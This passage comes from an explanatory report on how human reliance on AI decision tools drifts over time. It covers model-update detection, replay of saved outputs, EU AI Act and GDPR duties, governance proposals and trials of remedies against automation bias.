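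A tool that searches for documents can also change when its sources do. In *Invisible Source Skew*, Klonick and DiResta (2026) report that Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT Search from July 18 to August 7, 2026, but only 0.52% from August 14 to 17. Nobody outside OpenAI knows why. After a similar fall in September 2025, one leading explanation was that Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, so the cause may have been a change at a different company. A source can also go stale while the search settings stay the same. Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, appears not to have updated an article since April 24, 2026, but other AI systems still cite it. These figures cover which sources the answers drew on, but not whether the answers became less accurate.

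A new safety filter can make a model decline questions it used to answer, and a redesigned screen can hide a warning that staff used to read. The inputs may also change, for example when typed forms replace scanned letters. A change in the mix of cases can raise acceptance too. Suppose caseworkers accept 95% of recommendations on simple applications and 75% on complicated ones. If simple applications grow from 50% to 90% of the total, overall acceptance rises from 85% to 93%, although neither the tool nor the staff has changed.

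### Version drift and product drift

*Auditing a Moving Target* distinguishes two ways a provider can change what users get under a model's name. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes the infrastructure, safety filters, default settings or other parts of how the model is served. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model. Anthropic's redeployment of Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, was version drift. Google's decision to send requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from October 8 was product drift. Google announced the switch in a changelog, which a user who sees only the model's answers would miss.

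The paper also tested whether an audit result still holds a year later. The audit asked language models whether to invest in a start-up and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Each run had 5,400 requests. Of the four models audited in September 2025, two had been retired a year later and a third was no longer available by the same route. Only a dated version of GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name.

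Given an identical prompt, GPT-4.1 showed a weaker preference for founders from elite universities than it had the year before, down from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. Taken together, the nine effects in the audit had changed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.005). Five weeks later, the preference was almost unchanged at 0.38. Nothing in the model's responses would have shown an office relying on the first audit that its result was out of date.

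The evidence for this change is moderate. No single effect differed clearly under the paper's stricter test, which allowed for the small number of founder names. The 2025 responses also lack a record of which model answered, so the cause could be version drift or an unannounced replacement. The paper repeated each model only once, so it could not estimate how much results normally vary between runs.

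An office can check for unannounced changes to a model more cheaply than it can repeat an audit. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the letter "x" every hour and recorded the probabilities the models gave to the next word or word fragment. Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The method would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large gateway supplied the probabilities it needs.

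For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for prompts on which two possible next words are almost tied, so that a tiny change in the model can tip the answer from one to the other. The paper also notes that infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks. Both methods can reveal that something changed, but the office would still have to test the tool on its own cases to learn whether it had become better or worse.

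### When users' experience belongs to an older version

Caseworkers learn from experience where a tool often goes wrong. One may know that it underrates applicants with irregular wages, so she reads those files carefully. If an update fixes that weakness but introduces errors for large families, she will keep checking the wrong files. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls the underlying problem update opacity, which occurs when expert users cannot say why a model now gives a different output for the same input.

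Hatherley cites research by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which updates sharply reduced the accuracy of people working with AI until they learned how the new version behaved. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) summarises research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. A steady override rate is therefore weak evidence that a tool has stayed the same.

*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) extends the idea to changes in data pipelines, thresholds, interfaces and oversight procedures. In its imagined example, a hospital tool has helped doctors triage stroke patients for eight months. New scanner software alters the images, so the provider retrains the model. Its overall accuracy improves slightly, but it now recommends a transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores. The doctors still judge when to trust a recommendation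 based on the previous version.

Telling doctors about every update would overwhelm them, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. If *m(t)* is a set of measurements of the system at time *t*, and *t₀* is the date of deployment, the provider notifies users of an update at *tᵢ* when

Δ(*m(t₀)*, *m(tᵢ)*) > ε

Here Δ measures how much the system has changed since deployment, and ε is the largest change that needs no notice. Suppose ε is three percentage points of accuracy for elderly patients. If one update lowers accuracy from 90% to 88% and a second lowers it to 86%, the second triggers a notice because the total drop since deployment is four points.

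The rule works only if someone measures elderly patients separately. A doctor hired last month would also need a different starting point, because she has used only the latest version. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the question of whether such notices improve reliance to later research.

### Replaying old outputs

The most reliable way to rule out a change in the system is to test people on saved outputs. The housing office could save 800 past applications, with the recommendations and screens exactly as staff saw them, and have someone establish the right answers independently. It would split the applications at random into two sets, then give caseworkers one set in January and the other in July. The provider cannot alter saved recommendations, so a clear change in acceptance must come from the caseworkers or their circumstances.

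Suppose caseworkers accept 84% of live recommendations in January and 92% in July. In April, an update the office didn't know about raised the tool's accuracy from 80% to 90%. Caseworkers also accepted 84% of the saved recommendations in January, and 89% in July.

| | January, old model | July, replay of old outputs | July, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs per 1,000 | 800 | 800 | 900 |
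| Right outputs accepted | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40% | 65% | 65% |
| Total acceptance | 84% | 89% | 92% |
| Errors accepted per 1,000 | 80 | 130 | 65 |

The replay holds the outputs constant, so five of the eight points come from caseworkers accepting more wrong recommendations, and the other three come from the better model. The model's improvement also hides the loss of checking, because accepted errors still fell from 80 to 65 per 1,000. If staff had checked as well as they did in January, accepted errors would have fallen to 40.

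This division depends partly on which outputs the office uses for the comparison. If caseworkers had treated the new model's outputs as they treated the old model's in January, they would have accepted 89.5% of them. On that comparison, the model accounts for 5.5 points of the change and the caseworkers for 2.5, because lax checking raises acceptance less when there are fewer errors to accept.

The rise in accepted errors, from 40% to 65%, is the more useful result. With 80 wrong recommendations in each set, the 95% ranges are about 30–51% and 54–75%, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. The five-point rise in total acceptance is much less certain, and could be anywhere from near zero to nearly ten points.

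#### What a replay leaves open

Replay cannot show why the caseworkers changed. They may have noticed that the tool improved after April, so they checked its outputs less and carried that habit over to the old ones. The change in people would then be a result of the update and not legitimacy drift. Monthly replays could help settle this. If caseworkers were already accepting more of the old outputs by March, the April update could not have caused that rise.

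Caseworkers might also have become worse at judging applications, which would make them accept more errors even if they deferred to the tool no more than before. A second group that decides the same cases without seeing any recommendation can help distinguish worse judgment from greater deference. *Beyond AI advice* uses such a group to estimate acceptance when nobody has recorded people's first answers. Suppose 80% of caseworkers reject a wrong refusal when they decide alone, but only 30% do when they see the tool recommend it. The recommendation has lowered the rejection rate by 50 of a possible 80 percentage points, which gives an acceptance rate of 62.5%. If the rejection rate among caseworkers deciding alone falls from 80% over the year, unaided judgment has weakened.

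Caseworkers might remember individual applications, so each replay needs a fresh set. Acceptance can also change within a session. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) found that experts engaged less and less with AI advice when they received it continuously, and that withholding some of the advice limited the decline. The January and July sessions should therefore be equally long and present the cases in random order. To account for staff turnover, the office can limit the comparison to caseworkers who took part both times, though those who stay may differ from those who leave.

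### Studying a tool while it stays in use

Where replay is impractical, the next best option is to pin the model by using a dated version that the provider promises not to change. The office should also log the version behind each output, along with the system instructions, settings, retrieved documents and screen layout. This rules out changes made by the office and the vendor, and most product drift. It can miss version drift, because the GPT-4.1 in the investment audit was a dated version. Running the same 200 test applications through the tool every month would help catch that. An office could also run a model with public weights on its own hardware, which would give it full control over updates.

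Pinning keeps the model the same in real decisions as well as test sessions, but the staff and cases can still change. The office also gives up improvements while it keeps the old version. Eventually the provider retires that version, as OpenAI plans to do with this version of GPT-4.1 in January 2027.

A quicker option is to show newcomers and experienced caseworkers the same applications and recommendations on the same day. A difference between the two groups can't then be due to a system update or the mix of cases. But the groups may differ because sceptical caseworkers have left, or because experienced ones are better at reading files. Including experienced caseworkers from an office that has never used the tool would help separate the effect of using the tool from that of general job experience.

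A change in who uses a system can by itself have a large effect on how often people follow its suggestions. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, the lowest-performing fifth of agents followed 39.3% of AI suggestions and the highest-performing fifth followed 18.3%. If each fifth received the same number of suggestions, the average would be about 25%. If the two best-performing fifths then left, the average would rise to about 29% without any agent changing. The average can also rise when a tool is voluntary and the people who dislike it stop using it.

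An office can introduce the tool to its teams at different times, for example to one team in January, another in April and a third in July. By October the teams have nine, six and three months' experience, but all use the same version and have read the same news. If the January team accepts the most outputs, an event that affected every team equally cannot be the reason. Choosing the order by lot keeps managers from starting with the keenest team. Even then, the January team formed its habits on an earlier version of the tool, and with only three teams, one lax supervisor could produce the whole difference. With many teams, this design would probably be stronger than comparing new and experienced staff.

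A simple before-and-after comparison rules out very little, because the model, the cases and the staff may all have changed between the two dates. The office can improve it by including only staff who were there throughout and comparing similar applications. Neither step would detect an unannounced model update, so the comparison is mainly useful as a reason to investigate.

### Which published studies held the model fixed

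Studies that follow the same people using one unchanged AI model for months are hard to find. The closest is *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), in which people talked for four weeks to a chatbot that used GPT-4.1 and a single system prompt. An unannounced change to the model during that time is possible but unlikely, since Chauvin and colleagues detected none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints they monitored in 2025. However, the companionship study measured how people perceived a companion, which is different from whether they accept its advice.

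Two studies discussed earlier measured behaviour and come close to meeting the condition in other ways. Jones and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4.5, but each person had only five short conversations. Embi and Leonard tracked doctors' responses to the same clinical-trial alert for 36 weeks, long enough to show drift, but the alert was much simpler than a modern AI model.

Anthropic's study of Claude Code users does not meet the condition that the system stay the same, because both the models and the product changed. The long decline in compliance among Kentucky's judges does not meet it either, because it spans two risk tools.

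Surveys about AI in general have a similar problem. Perceived reliability rose over the three waves of *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), but the answers concern AI as a category, so better tools could account for some of the rise. The share of participants who considered AI use at work "not cheating" also rose, from 57.1% to about 70%. For private use, the share rose from 76.2% to 83.3% and then fell to 65.2%.

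*Tailored to you* (2026) used daily measures to compare ways of personalising a language model. Sustained exposure affected how competent and useful people found the AI more than personalisation did. This is consistent with familiarity raising acceptance, but it is evidence of legitimacy drift only if the model stayed the same throughout.

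## What law and governance practice do when reliance changes

Suppose a replay of old outputs shows that the housing office's caseworkers accept more wrong recommendations than they did in January, although the tool has not changed. Whether anyone has to act on that result depends on what triggers a new review under the rules. The trigger may be a change in the system, in its purpose, or in how people use it. In legitimacy drift only people's use changes, so a rule triggered only by software updates will not require a review.

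### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sets its main requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include tools that public authorities use to decide who receives essential benefits, so the housing tool would qualify if the office were in the EU. Several provisions could lead someone to re-examine the tool after deployment.

| Provision | What must happen | What prompts it |
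|---|---|---|
| Articles 3(23) and 43 | The provider repeats its conformity assessment | A "substantial modification" of the system |
| Article 25 | The deployer takes on the provider's duties | The deployer substantially modifies the system, or gives it a new high-risk purpose |
| Article 26 | The deployer monitors the system and reports risks | Whatever the provider's instructions say to watch |
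| Article 27 | Public bodies and some companies update their assessment of the effects on people's rights | The deployer considers that its process or its oversight has changed |
| Article 72 | The provider monitors the system's performance | Data from deployers and other sources |

A substantial modification is a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A change in caseworkers' habits can't meet this definition because it leaves the system unchanged.

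Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with overreliance directly. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to "remain aware" of automation bias. A vendor could try to comply with an on-screen warning and a working override button. Both would still be there in month 12, when the caseworkers catch far fewer errors. A regulator could argue that oversight is no longer effective, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch.

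Under Article 26, the office must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool according to the vendor's instructions. If the instructions require relabeling a sample of accepted recommendations every quarter, the office has to do so. If they cover only outages and error messages, it can probably comply without measuring reliance. The office must keep the tool's logs for at least six months, but if it deletes them after that, it can't compare this December with last January.

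Article 27 of the EU AI Act applies most directly to drift. Before first using the tool, the office must describe the process the tool will be part of and how people will oversee it. If the office later considers that either has changed, it must update the description. An office that described the score as a second opinion would have to correct the description once staff began closing cases on the score alone. But the duty depends on the office noticing the change, and Article 27 does not say how often to check.

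*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Articles 14 and 26 and the definition of substantial modification unchanged. It dropped a planned compulsory template for providers' monitoring under Article 72 and instead requires the European Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027. That guidance could recommend collecting data on how many wrong outputs people accept, which Article 72 does not mention.

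### Tools exempt from the high-risk rules

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed tool that does not materially influence decisions. The tool must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review
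- it prepares for an assessment

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. A tool that files visa documents into fixed folders could be exempt, but one that labels them "useful" or "less useful" could not. A tool that recommends an outcome in a particular case is too influential to count as preparatory. No tool that profiles people can be exempt, which rules out the housing score because it evaluates applicants' personal circumstances.

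Adding a human sign-off does not change a tool's class either, because the class depends on the tool's intended purpose. This rule is useful protection against drift. The housing vendor can't avoid the high-risk duties by promising that caseworkers will treat the score as advice, so the tool stays high-risk whether or not they do.

The approach works less well for a tool that starts out exempt. One of the Commission's examples is a tool that shows officials the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision without analysing the case. Suppose that after a year officials refuse any application for which the tool lists an exclusion clause first. The tool now decides cases in practice, but its provider assessed it before selling it, and the officials' habits have not changed the purpose the provider intended. An authority that suspects the tool is wrongly classified can investigate, though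 it would still have to start from that purpose.

If managers told staff to use the list this way, the office would arguably have given the tool a new purpose and taken on a provider's duties under Article 25. It is less clear whether those duties would apply if the practice grew without anyone deciding on it. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

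Commentators disagree about how much actual reliance matters. BRCC's *When does AI become “high-risk”?*, a commentary for employers, reports that how people make decisions in practice remains relevant. The European Commission's draft guidelines give this limited support, since they call intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether a tool is on the high-risk list. The law firm Freshfields reads the draft as counting human involvement only as part of an argument for exemption. The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on the draft ran until July 23, 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026).

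### When the duties start

The duties in Articles 14, 26 and 27 do not apply yet. The Omnibus moved their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for tools like the housing score, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act will cover a high-risk system already on the market at the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus recitals apply this rule to each type and model, so a company could buy a hiring tool in 2029 and stay outside the high-risk rules if the vendor had first sold the same design in 2027. The rule therefore exempts tools whose influence grows while their design stays the same, which are the tools in which legitimacy drift can occur. But tools for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design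 changes.

The Omnibus also weakened the general duty to train staff. Deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but need not guarantee any particular level. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that the stricter competence rules in Article 26 still apply to high-risk systems.

The United States has no general requirement that deployers monitor systems against the conditions under which they were approved, according to *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), which argues for independent certification.

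### When a score becomes a decision

European data protection law comes closer to making reliance the test. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how Article 22 applies to a score that one company produces and another uses.

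SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a poor score to a woman identified as OQ, and a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the score. It told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision by the credit agency if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency would owe applicants no explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

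The ruling implies that a score can become a decision if lenders start to rely on it more, even if the formula stays the same. Suppose a lender refuses 60% of applicants with low scores in its first year and 97% in its third, though the applicants are similar. In the third year, the agency that produces the score may need one of the grounds that Article 22 allows, which are necessity for a contract, authorisation by law and explicit consent. Applicants would also gain safeguards, including the right to contest the decision and to have a person intervene.

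The court did not say how much reliance counts as "strong", or when an agency must check for it. The agency may not see its customers' decisions. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions is also imperfect evidence of reliance, because the lender might have refused most of the same people without the score.

The housing office both uses the score and makes the decision, so the question is whether its caseworkers contribute anything. Guidelines that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 treat a decision as solely automated if someone routinely applies a generated profile without any real influence on the result. Under these guidelines, the housing office could come under Article 22 as its caseworkers stop reading files. An applicant would have to prove that the caseworkers had stopped, without access to the logs.

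### Proposals from governance practice

*Board Oversight of AI*, Erpenbach's July 2026 post on a University of Oxford law blog, proposes a "functional continuity review", a periodic check that a system still shapes the same decision, carries the same risk and falls under the same duty as when the company's board approved it. At each review, directors would ask what the system now does and who relies on it. They would also treat a major model update, a new provider or a new link to other software as a possible reason to reopen the approval.

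The review is aimed at function shift, and it would probably catch the change in the housing office if reviewers studied how staff handled real cases. Asking staff might not be enough, since people who have stopped checking can still describe themselves as careful. The events on Erpenbach's list would not help catch the change either, because each happens on a specific date and the caseworkers' habits changed gradually. Catching it would depend mostly on the periodic check, but Erpenbach sets no interval or measure for that check and reports no trial of it.

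*AI and the Accountability Lag*, from Stanford Law School, uses the term "accountability elasticity" to compare growth in a system's use with growth in the institution's capacity to explain, intervene, hear challenges and correct mistakes. The article gives no formula but suggests asking which of these capacities would grow if use increased a hundredfold. Economists calculate an elasticity by dividing one percentage change by another. If the housing office's applications rose by 100% and its hours for reading files and hearing appeals rose by 20%, its elasticity would be 0.2.

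This measure would detect an office whose workload had outgrown its reviewers' capacity, which is a common cause of drift. It would miss the change among the housing caseworkers, because they began to check less while the number of applications stayed level. A low figure could also be harmless in an office with plenty of spare capacity. Nobody appears to have tested whether institutions with lower elasticity make more errors or correct fewer.

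*Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes three kinds of controls that some organisations already use. Rules-based controls set limits and tests for a model, "ex-post alignment" compares its results with outside standards, and propagation-risk controls look for errors that spread between connected systems. The paper draws on interviews with senior staff at seven organisations, including Microsoft, Nasdaq, Barclays and Danske Bank, and on documents from more than 40 other financial institutions.

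At one bank, risk teams ran each new lending model on 100 existing client files, and relationship managers compared its recommendations with their own assessments. The bank approved the model only once the two agreed well enough and staff understood the remaining disagreements. Sample reviews continued after launch. These reviews could reveal drift if managers judged the files without seeing the model's answer. Otherwise, a manager who had come to defer to the model would agree with it more often, and the bank might mistake this for evidence that the model was working.

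Lanzolla and colleagues also recommend comparing a system's intended use with the decisions people actually make, which is the control most likely to reveal a function shift. But they recommend ex-post alignment, including training users to question outputs, mainly for systems that keep learning after launch. For narrow systems with fixed models, they recommend only the rules-based controls, overlooking that users may change even if the model doesn't.

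Lanzolla and colleagues describe a global bank that found its fraud alerts were often sound, but teams sent them to the wrong place, duplicated them or contacted customers before anyone had confirmed the fraud. The bank mapped each step and gave each team clearer authority. The researchers report that this reduced delays and overload, but they give no figures, and their evidence comes largely from the people responsible for the controls.

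### Trials of remedies

#### Deciding before seeing the output

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw its advice, and others had to wait for the advice or click to request it. Taken together, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more than others.

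Experts who decide before seeing an AI's advice may reject good advice as well as bad. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Recording an answer first did not slow them down, but they would have examined the X-rays anyway.

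The time required is much greater where staff have stopped examining cases. Reading the 400 applications that the housing office closes unread each month would take 133 hours. Reading a random tenth of them with the score hidden would take about 13 hours. Staff would then still judge some cases without the score, though this would not restore careful review of every case.

#### Requiring reasons

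The best evidence on making people justify an easy choice comes from antibiotic prescribing rather than AI. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (Meeker et al., 2016) reports a randomised trial in 47 American primary care practices over 18 months. In some practices, doctors who prescribed antibiotics for an infection that did not need them had to type a reason, which appeared in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 23.2% to 5.2% of visits in those practices and from 24.1% to 13.1% in the control practices, so the requirement accounted for about seven percentage points of the drop.

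The effect partly faded after the requirement ended. Linder and colleagues (2017) found that over the following year the rate in those practices rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while it kept falling in the control practices. A housing office that asked for reasons during one bad quarter and then dropped the rule might see the effect fade too.

The result may not apply to accepting AI outputs. A doctor who prescribes against the guidelines has to defend an unusual choice, but a caseworker who accepts a correct score can write "score confirmed by file" every time. If a text assistant drafts the reason, the requirement takes her no effort and probably achieves little. A requirement to cite a fact from the file that the score does not contain would be harder to meet without reading the file. At two minutes each, 1,000 such reasons a month would take about 33 hours.

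#### Periodic work without AI

A short return to manual work can restore attention. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had people fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines. At first, participants missed many of the automation's failures. Some then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes and afterwards detected significantly more failures. The experiment had three half-hour sessions, so it does not show how often an office would need to repeat the exercise over a year.

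Aviation also offers some evidence about which skills need practice. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. By analogy, a caseworker should practise judging how urgent a family's need is, because she is more likely to lose that skill than the ability to type up the decision.

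#### Training

Telling people about automation bias is easy, but it is probably one of the weakest remedies. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions do not prevent the bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. This is a problem for Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which relies heavily on people being aware of the bias.

Training works better when it includes real failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than the others, but still not completely. The effect may wear off once people return to work and rarely see a failure. Deliberately planting errors for staff to catch could make it last longer, but would take staff time.

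#### Routes of appeal

Appeals can correct wrong decisions even if the first reviewer has stopped checking, but only if people file them. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reported that in 2023 private Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. These figures are not specific to AI. People with strong cases are also probably more likely to appeal, so unchallenged denials may have been wrong less often.

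Because few people appeal, appeals take little staff time per decision but are a poor replacement for checking. If the housing office refused 300 people a month and 12% appealed, spending an hour on each appeal would take 36 hours a month. The person who hears the appeal should also read the file before seeing the score. Article 86 of the AI Act will give people affected by certain high-risk systems a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision. An office that has not noticed a function shift will describe the role the system used to have.

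### When checking does more harm than good

These remedies encourage people to disagree with a system more often, which makes decisions worse if their disagreements are usually wrong. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, a small difference). Working together tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the people and increase it where the people were better.

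*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail judges who could override a risk tool. When they overrode it, about 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done, and the other 10% did better. A rule that made every judge override less would therefore have improved most judges' decisions but restricted the few whose overrides were better than the tool's recommendations.

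The housing office can calculate roughly when full review stops being worthwhile. As before, *p* is the tool's accuracy, and *H* and *F* are the shares of wrong and right outputs that reviewers reject. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, review prevents more errors than it causes only while

(1 − *p*) · *H* > *p* · *F*

which means that *p* must be below *H* / (*H* + *F*). At the caseworkers' month 1 rates of 60% and 5%, the limit is 0.60/0.65, or about 92%. The tool is right 90% of the time, so review helps slightly. If an update made it right 97% of the time and the caseworkers reviewed it as before, they would correct 18 of its 30 errors per 1,000 outputs but introduce about 49 of their own, and total errors would double from 30 to about 61.

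The answer changes if the mistakes are not equally harmful. If accepting a wrong output does four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the limit rises to about 98%, and review is still worthwhile. The office also has to account for the delay that review causes. In a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians, Strom and colleagues (2010) tested a drug warning that doctors could not easily dismiss. Doctors heeded 57% of these warnings, compared with 13.5% in the control group, but the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had waited too long for treatment they needed.

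If the law reserves a decision for a person, accuracy alone doesn't justify letting a tool make it. An office could let the tool approve clear cases and have caseworkers read every file before a refusal. Before the tool could refuse people on its own, someone with the authority to change the rule would have to change it.

### Whether required oversight legitimises flawed systems

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that call for people to supervise government algorithms and argues that requiring such oversight can make matters worse. The evidence suggests that people are largely unable to do the supervising these policies expect. The policies therefore, he argues, legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms by giving a false sense of security, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the front-line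 staff who sign the decisions.

The second problem bears directly on legitimacy drift. The sentence "a caseworker reviewed this decision" in a refusal letter gives the score more authority with the applicant, the manager and perhaps a court. That sentence stays in the letter even as the review shrinks from 20 minutes to a few seconds. An employee's name on a MiDAS fraud finding could mislead people in the same way.

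The strongest evidence against Green's pessimism comes from Allegheny County's child-welfare tool. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a period when a technical fault made the tool show some wrong risk scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had other information about the families and apparently used it. The study covers one agency with experienced staff, but it shows that people can catch an algorithm's errors in real work without anyone telling them of the fault.

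Oversight may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that a person in the process can explain a decision, treat the people affected with dignity, or take responsibility for the result. These are good reasons to keep a caseworker even if she catches few errors, but they are weaker if she has no time to read the file, because she can't explain or answer for a decision she hasn't considered.

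Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its planned oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. He does not propose removing people from decisions. The Allegheny study is the kind of evidence he asks for, so it counts against his general pessimism more than against his proposal. A small housing office might be unable to afford a proper study. It could share one with other offices that use the same tool, but would still have to check its own staff, whose workload and habits may differ.

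Reviewers may catch fewer errors a year after launch, so evidence from before the launch can become outdated, as a model audit does after an update. Green's test would therefore have to be repeated during use, and approval would lapse if the office could no longer show that its reviewers catch enough errors to justify relying on them.
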